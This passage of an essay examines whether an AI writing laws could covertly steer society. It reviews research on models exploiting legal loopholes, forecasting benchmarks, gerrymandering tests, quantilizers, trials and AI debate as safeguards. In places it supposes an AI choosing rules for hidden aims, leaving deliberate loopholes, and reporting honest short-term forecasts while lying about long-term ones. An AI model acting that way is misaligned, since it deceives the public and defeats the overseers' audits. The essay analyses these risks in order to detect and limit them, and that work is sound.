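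The model may have remembered some of these loopholes rather than worked them out, since the researchers had collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents. Memory is a less likely explanation for the results in the invented worlds, where the trained model found 52.1% of the planted loopholes and the untrained one found 60.6% by writing many plans. Both could still have recognised familiar types of loophole in new settings, though good tax lawyers also find loopholes this way.

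Liu and colleagues also used Gemini to classify which strategies matched known loopholes, so they compared its classifications with human ones. Two reviewers judged 100 pairs of a strategy and the real rule change it might match. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's classifications matched the final verdict on 93, for a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers also accepted 89.8% of the actions that Gemini had identified in a sample of the plans.

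These checks make it credible that the model found real loopholes. They don't show that a plan would earn as much in practice as it did in the simulation, because a model also supplied the outcomes. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence that this can happen, not as a measure of economic damage.

The model kept finding loopholes after earlier ones were closed. In five settings, the researchers ran 100 rounds instead of ten, and the model found between 12 and 65 different loopholes in each setting. Its best scores mostly came early, so the new rules made exploitation less rewarding. But many of these rules banned the visible features of a strategy and missed what made it work, and the model's later plans often kept the same idea in more compliant language. Multiplying the penalties by twenty delayed the model's first success, but it still found most of the historical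 loopholes. When the researchers asked the model to judge its own strategies, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.

To find a loophole, a system must work out what one clever person could do under the current rules. The simulations fixed everyone else's responses in advance. A rule-setter, by contrast, must predict what happens once millions of people have responded to the rules and to one another. Under England's window tax, any householder could see that bricking up a window would save money, but predicting the tax's effect on the country's homes would have been much harder.

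Still, an AI good at finding loopholes could use that skill to write rules. It could close loopholes that might spoil its plans, or deliberately leave one that led people where it wanted them to go. Schneier notes that lobbyists already get special provisions into tax laws, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator's knowledge. Schneier, like Liu and colleagues, also points out that the public could use the same systems to examine draft laws, so an AI's advantage in foreseeing loopholes, at least, might not last long.

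### Forecasting the next few months

Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring foresight, because forecasters have to predict events that haven't happened yet. Tournaments usually score them with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

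*Foresight Arena* (2026) reviews results from ForecastBench, a continually updated test.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record) | 0.096 |
| General public | about 0.121 |
| Best language models, shown the human crowd's forecast where there was one | about 0.122 |
| Best language models on their own | about 0.136 |

A forecaster who was always 89% sure and right 89% of the time would score 0.096, and one who was always 84% sure and right 84% of the time would score 0.136. The models therefore did about as well as ordinary people but worse than experts. They included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, which date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is better evidence of language models' early forecasting ability than of their current ability.

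Groups of models can do better than single ones. *Foresight Arena* also describes a three-month tournament in which researchers combined the forecasts of twelve language models and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the combined forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 people. This does not show that the two were equally good, since a tournament with a limited number of questions can easily miss a modest difference.

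Professional forecasters were still well ahead of automated ones in early 2025, judging by a headline cited in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). In May, the forecasting site Metaculus titled its first-quarter results "Pro forecasters crush bots". In November 2025, *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) still described language models as approaching but not surpassing human forecasters.

People can also use models to improve their own forecasts. *From Prediction to Foresight* reports that forecasters became 23% more accurate with help from language models. The foresight gap therefore also depends on which models the public can use. If people had access to models as good as the AI, they might close much of the gap, even in fields where they could never compete unaided. But they would have to trust those models, and a rule-setter with an aim to hide would have a reason to keep its best model private.

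Language models have some clear advantages as forecasters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that they can take in information on thousands of subjects and revise their predictions quickly when news arrives. It also says that social systems can be predicted only up to some limit, and that "we do not yet know where that ceiling lies". If the best human forecasters are near the ceiling, even a superintelligence could not do much better. If they are far below it, their scores are a poor guide to what an AI could eventually do.

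### From one quarter to several decades

Someone who forecasts well a few months ahead may still be unable to predict what a rule package will do over decades, because small errors have longer to grow and people have longer to adapt. A rule-setter also has to compare packages, while forecasters of ordinary events can often do well by projecting current trends. A forecaster might correctly predict that half the population will live in large cities by 2076 and still not know which property tax would raise that share.

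Some experiments on designed incentives are closer to what a rule-setter has to do. Koster and colleagues predicted how people would behave under an unfamiliar rule by using imitation players, but only over about forty rounds of a simple game. Even specialists badly misjudged the effect of automatic enrolment over the five years that Choi and colleagues studied. It isn't clear whether an AI would have identified in advance which records to combine to avoid that mistake.

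Forecasting errors also matter more when an AI searches for the best package than when it competes in a tournament. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, a short essay based on his report, Schneier describes a simulation in which a program had to get a figure across a distant finish line. The program made the figure very tall and let it fall over the line instead of learning to make it run. Similarly, if an AI tried out a million rule packages on simulated citizens, the best-scoring package might come out on top because of an error in the simulation. The more packages the AI tried, the more chances it would have to find such errors.

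The formula for the rule-setter's gain allows for ordinary forecasting errors, but it assumes that forecasts are as reliable for extreme packages as for typical ones. If they are less reliable for extreme packages, the gain from searching a million packages would be smaller than the formula suggests. The rule-setter could guard against this by running several different simulations and keeping only packages that did well in all of them, but this would help only if the simulations didn't share errors.

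To test long-range foresight convincingly, researchers could ask an AI to rank rule packages by their effects after twenty or thirty years, without telling it what happened. Some past rules would be suitable, such as the spending limits of Oregon's school districts, but a language model may have read about the results. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model only on documents from before the rules took effect, or by using unpublished records. They could also ask current systems to register forecasts for rules that governments are adopting now, then check those forecasts after one year, five years and so on.

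If the AI's forecasts had a correlation of 0.5 with the results, about 30 independent comparisons would be enough to distinguish its skill from guesswork four times out of five. If the correlation were only 0.1, it would take nearly 800, and few kinds of rule have that many separate and comparable histories. Yet in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.1 still gave a rule-setter with a million packages a small advantage, so an AI could have a little useful foresight that nobody could detect.

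The test would also have to include economists and members of the public, because a high score for the AI would reveal a foresight gap only if they did worse on the same cases, even with good models to help them. Some cases should involve rules that change one another's effects, as the rule on small pension accounts did with automatic enrolment, because an AI that could judge rules only one at a time would have little advantage in choosing a package. Others should be packages that the AI itself had picked as the best of many, because errors in its simulations would be most likely to show there.

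It would be especially informative to see how the AI's accuracy changed as it forecast further ahead. If its forecasts correlated at 0.5 with the results after one year, 0.45 after five and 0.4 after twenty, it would be reasonable to think that the AI could choose rules for their effects over several decades. If the correlation fell to zero after five years, the sceptics would be right about fixed rules, however well the AI did in tournaments. But an AI that could amend its rules every year might still steer a society with forecasts that short.

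## Ways to detect or limit steering through rules

In the example of twenty legal details, the rule-setter's gain depended on how many packages it could choose from, how well its forecasts matched the results, and how widely the packages' outcomes varied. The harm also depends on how long people must live with a package before they can change it. Most remedies reduce one of these four factors, but they usually also limit the good the rule-setter could do. People can also look for signs of steering in the package itself, and the best-developed method comes from disputes over electoral maps.

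### Testing electoral maps

In 2012, Democratic candidates for Congress won more than half the votes in North Carolina but only four of the thirteen seats. This could be the result of *gerrymandering*, drawing district boundaries to favour a party, or an accident of where Democrats live. To find out which, Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina*, generated about 24,000 other maps. Their program repeatedly makes small random changes to a map, favouring maps that score well on public criteria, none of which mention parties. Most of the criteria came from a bill in the state legislature. Districts had to have equal populations, be connected and compact, and split few counties, and two of them had to contain enough African-American voters to affect who won.

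The researchers then recounted the real votes from 2012 and 2016 under every map, assuming that people would vote for the same party regardless of the boundaries. Fewer than 1% of the maps gave the same split of seats as the legislature's 2012 map or its 2016 replacement, both of which strongly favoured Republicans. A map drawn by a bipartisan panel of retired judges gave the same split as 39% of the maps with the 2012 votes and 28% with the 2016 votes.

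Herschlag and colleagues also compared each of the three maps with about 2,500 others that differed from it only slightly. Small changes to the boundaries made the legislature's maps less partisan but had little effect on the partisanship of the judges' map. If almost any small change to a map makes it worse for one party, somebody probably tuned it for that party.

Similar evidence reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). One expert had generated 3,000 maps using the legislature's own criteria, except party advantage. Every map would have produced at least one more Democratic seat than the 2016 map, and 77% would have produced three or four more. The plaintiffs had little need for statistics to show the purpose, because the co-chair of the legislature's redistricting committee had said, "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats," and the committee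 had listed "Partisan Advantage" among its criteria.

The plaintiffs still lost, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that federal courts could not decide such cases, because the Constitution gives no standard for how much partisanship is too much. He also objected to measuring a map against the gerrymanderers' own criteria, since different criteria would make different maps look typical. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a map more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives was too much by any measure. The decision left states free to set their own limits, and Florida's supreme court had already struck down a map under an amendment to the state constitution. According to *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025), many cases continue at the state level.

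### From maps to rules

The method works well for maps because everyone knows which outcome to measure. An auditor of an AI's rules wouldn't know whether to look at the size of cities, the number of children or something nobody had thought of. Suppose the auditor checked 100 unrelated outcomes and flagged any package that was among the most extreme 1% on at least one of them. A package chosen at random would be flagged 63% of the time. The auditor could instead flag only results that one package in 10,000 would reach, but would then miss an AI that steered more gently.

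An AI may also have a good reason to choose an unusual package of rules. If its announced aim is to make people richer, and the packages that do this also move people into cities, an innocent choice will look like an attempt to move people into cities. The auditor should therefore compare the package only with others that achieve the announced aim about as well.

Maps can also be tested immediately, because researchers can recount old votes. Nobody can replay fifty years of family life under a different property tax, so an auditor would have to rely on forecasts, and it matters a great deal whose forecasts they are. The test of nearby maps, for example, adapts easily to rules. The auditor changes one of the twenty details at a time and asks how each change would affect the cities. If each detail has a separate effect, and the AI chose the package with its highest forecast for cities, all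 twenty changes will lower the AI's forecast. That would happen for about one in a million packages chosen at random.

Now suppose the auditor uses a separate model that is as good as the AI's but makes unrelated mistakes. If both models' forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the auditor will find on average that about twelve of the twenty changes lower the city share, compared with ten for a random package. That difference is too small to be convincing, so even a good independent model is a poor way to catch the AI. The auditor needs the forecasts the AI made when it was choosing the changes.

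Finding alternatives to compare is easier for twenty yes-or-no details than for maps, since a computer can list every combination. For a whole code of law, the auditor would have to take a sample, and even the map researchers disagree about how to sample. Herschlag and colleagues say there is no "correct" way to weight the maps, though their results changed little when they tried other weightings. According to the 2025 paper, it is also still unclear how to tell whether a program has run long enough for its maps to be representative. Roberts's objection applies to rules too, because an AI that helped write the public tests could write them so that its favourite package looked ordinary.

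### Letting chance decide

The simplest way to stop an AI from picking its preferred package is to draw one at random from all the admissible ones. The AI's forecasts then have no influence on the result. The draw has to use random numbers that the AI doesn't control, and it has to be final, because an AI that could ask for eight draws and keep the one it preferred would be choosing from eight packages. However, people also lose any benefit from the forecasts, including warnings of disaster.

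Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks its options by how good it expects them to be, then picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best. The options come from a starting distribution, such as the things a human might plausibly do.

Drawing at random from the best hundredth of packages limits the damage from harms that the ranking overlooks. Each of those packages is 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole list, so an overlooked harm can be at most 100 times as large, on average, as it would be in that draw. The table applies this limit to the earlier example, in which the AI wants larger cities and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the results.

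| How the package is chosen | Expected share in cities | Largest possible increase in an overlooked harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all packages | 50.0% | none |
| Random draw from the best half | 51.6% | 2 times |
| Best of eight packages drawn at random | 52.8% | 8 times |
| Random draw from the best tenth | 53.5% | 10 times |
| Random draw from the best hundredth | 55.3% | 100 times |
| Best of all 1,048,576 | 59.7% | about a million times |

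The eight-package menu gives the AI less than a third of the gain it would get from the full list. Under the same limit on harm, a quantilizer that drew from the best eighth of packages would put 53.3% of people in cities, compared with 52.8% for the best of eight. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other method does better within such a limit.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its starting distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. The table supports this, since its two columns of figures rise together. A quantilizer also has a more basic weakness against steering. It protects people from harms the AI overlooked, but if the AI secretly ranks packages by the size of cities, a draw from the top hundredth still gives it more than half of what it wanted.

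The limit also depends on the starting list. If nearly every package on it would raise rents, the random draw offers no protection against that, so people need to control what goes on the list. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. One reason is that the limits multiply. An AI that amended its rules ten times, drawing from the best tenth each time, could make an overlooked harm ten billion times as likely as ten plain draws would.

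### Leaving less to choose

People could instead settle most of the details themselves. If they decided seventeen of the twenty and left three to the AI, it would have eight packages to choose from. These would share seventeen answers, so they would differ much less than eight packages drawn from the full list. If each detail has its own separate effect, the AI's expected gain would fall from about seven percentage points to about one. This safeguard fails if the AI advises people on which three details to leave open, since it could suggest the three that affect cities most.

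Another option is to limit how much any package can do. For example, a constitution could bar property tax rates in cities and villages from differing by more than one percentage point. If limits like this halved the variation in outcomes, they would halve the AI's gain however many packages it had. Shortening the list would achieve the same reduction only if people cut it from a million packages to about 80. But the limits would also halve the good that the AI could do through the same rules, and they work only for effects that people have thought of, so a cap on tax differences would not limit effects on school places.

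The strictest limit is for people to write the rules and let the AI only comment on them. People then get warnings about mistakes but miss good ideas they would never have had themselves. The AI can still steer a little by choosing which mistakes to mention. A larger danger is that people stop writing the rules themselves.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Transportation planned to have AI do much of its rule-writing. According to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, the department wanted to use Google's Gemini to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel said that a draft shouldn't take Gemini more than 20 minutes, and that "we want good enough". A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation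 rule, which it had not yet published.

Other agencies have used AI to find rules to remove. The Treasury reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Virginia's governor ordered every state agency to use software from Vulcan Technologies, hoping to cut regulation by a third. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, adds that no regulation requires a human to draft a law.

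Some of this is more a goal than current practice. The Environmental Protection Agency listed 82 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, but National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that many were routine, such as scheduling meetings and comparing documents. The officials said they wanted speed and fewer regulations, and none of these reports suggests that an AI chose rules for their effects on society decades later.

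American regulations written by AI still go through the usual checks. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that an agency must generally publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule in detail. Courts can then strike down a rule that is arbitrary or badly explained. These checks would catch careless drafting better than steering, because a set of rules can steer people even if each rule is reasonable and well explained. Agencies are also starting to use AI in the checks themselves. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

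A court case about grants shows that human control over AI can mean little in practice. In 2025, two members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT whether hundreds of humanities grants related to diversity programmes. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that the team adopted its answers wholesale and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026, a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. It refused to let the government blame the chatbot, since DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The ChatGPT exchange provided unusually clear evidence of the government's motive.

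Challengers will rarely have such evidence about a regulation. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't say which regulations they wrote with AI, and that readers may not be able to tell (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Agencies may also know little about the model. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment argues that the rules for commercial purchases make it hard for the government to demand a model's training data or audit logs. An auditor who needed the AI's own forecasts would face the same obstacle.

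### Expiry dates, trials and amendments

If people can't tell whether an AI is steering them, they can at least avoid committing themselves for fifty years. A package could expire after ten years unless people voted to renew it. But ten years may be too short to reveal the effect. Suppose a package steadily increases the share of people living in cities, adding ten percentage points over fifty years. After ten years it will have added two. If unpredictable events also move the share up or down by about one point a year, they will typically have moved it by about three points in that time, so voters would probably not notice the package's effect.

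Renewal can also become a habit. In 1842 Britain's Parliament brought back income tax for only three years, but it has kept extending the tax and now renews it every year. An expiry date can also give more power to whoever proposes the renewal. If the country would have no property law once the package lapsed, voters would accept almost any proposal, as in the town whose superintendent could threaten to close the schools. It would be safer for the previous rules to come back into force automatically.

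Trying the rules in some towns first makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose 100 towns chosen at random adopt the package and another 100 keep the old rules. National events affect both groups alike, and local fluctuations largely average out. After ten years, the measured difference would usually be within half a point of the true effect, so an effect of two points would be easy to detect. If people disliked the effect, only the trial towns would have to restore the old rules.

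Trials delay the benefits of a good package, and their results can be misleading. A town that cuts its taxes may grow by attracting people from the next town, which can't happen when every town cuts them. Trials can also miss effects that appear late. An AI that knew a trial would last ten years could choose a package that began to affect cities in the fifteenth year.

The other safeguard is to let people amend the rules at any time and give the AI no power to do so. This is harder to maintain if the rules amend themselves. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq (2022) discuss laws that contain a learning algorithm, such as a pollution standard that adjusts its own targets as companies change their behaviour. They see an advantage in this, because the people who build the algorithm must state precisely what it should achieve. But they warn that the important human judgements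 move to the design stage, where the people subject to the law may not see them. A law that keeps adapting could also continue to impose the aims of a majority that is long gone, and an AI's aims could persist in the same way after the AI is gone.

The United Arab Emirates moved towards continuously amending its laws in April 2025, when its cabinet approved a system that would use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes. People would still decide whether to accept the changes, but the system could keep adjusting its proposals as results came in.

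All three safeguards reduce the stability that made fixed rules attractive. A family choosing a 30-year mortgage under a tax that expires in ten years can be sure of the tax for only the first decade. Governments could let people who had relied on an old rule keep its benefits, but the rule would then continue to shape society after people had voted to end it.

### Publishing forecasts and arguing over them

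Making the AI publish its forecasts would take far fewer resources. It could forecast a long list of outcomes, chosen by people, for the package it proposes and for each package that differs by one detail. An auditor could then use these forecasts to run the test of nearby packages. If the AI had chosen its package to fill the cities and reported its forecasts honestly, the pattern would be obvious.

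The AI could also lie in its forecasts. People could check the forecasts for the first few years, and if those were accurate, that would be some reason to trust it. But an AI could forecast those years honestly and then lie about the fiftieth, which nobody could check in time. Published forecasts can also change what happens. If the AI says that a city will grow, people may buy homes there, and the city may grow because of the forecast.

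A rival AI might expose a false or missing forecast. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

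Zachary Kenton and colleagues found a more limited benefit the same year, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

Debate might therefore help reveal facts that the AI knows and the public doesn't, such as which families would move for a small tax cut. It is less likely to settle what those families' grandchildren will do, because the debaters in these experiments could quote a story as evidence, and there is no comparable source for events that haven't happened yet. Two AIs with similar training might also make the same mistakes or have the same reasons to withhold information.

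The rival could rely on the AI's own forecasts, which would be easier than predicting the size of cities fifty years ahead itself. It could look for another admissible package that did just as well on every aim the AI had announced but, according to those forecasts, would affect cities differently. The AI would then have to explain to the public why it hadn't chosen that package.
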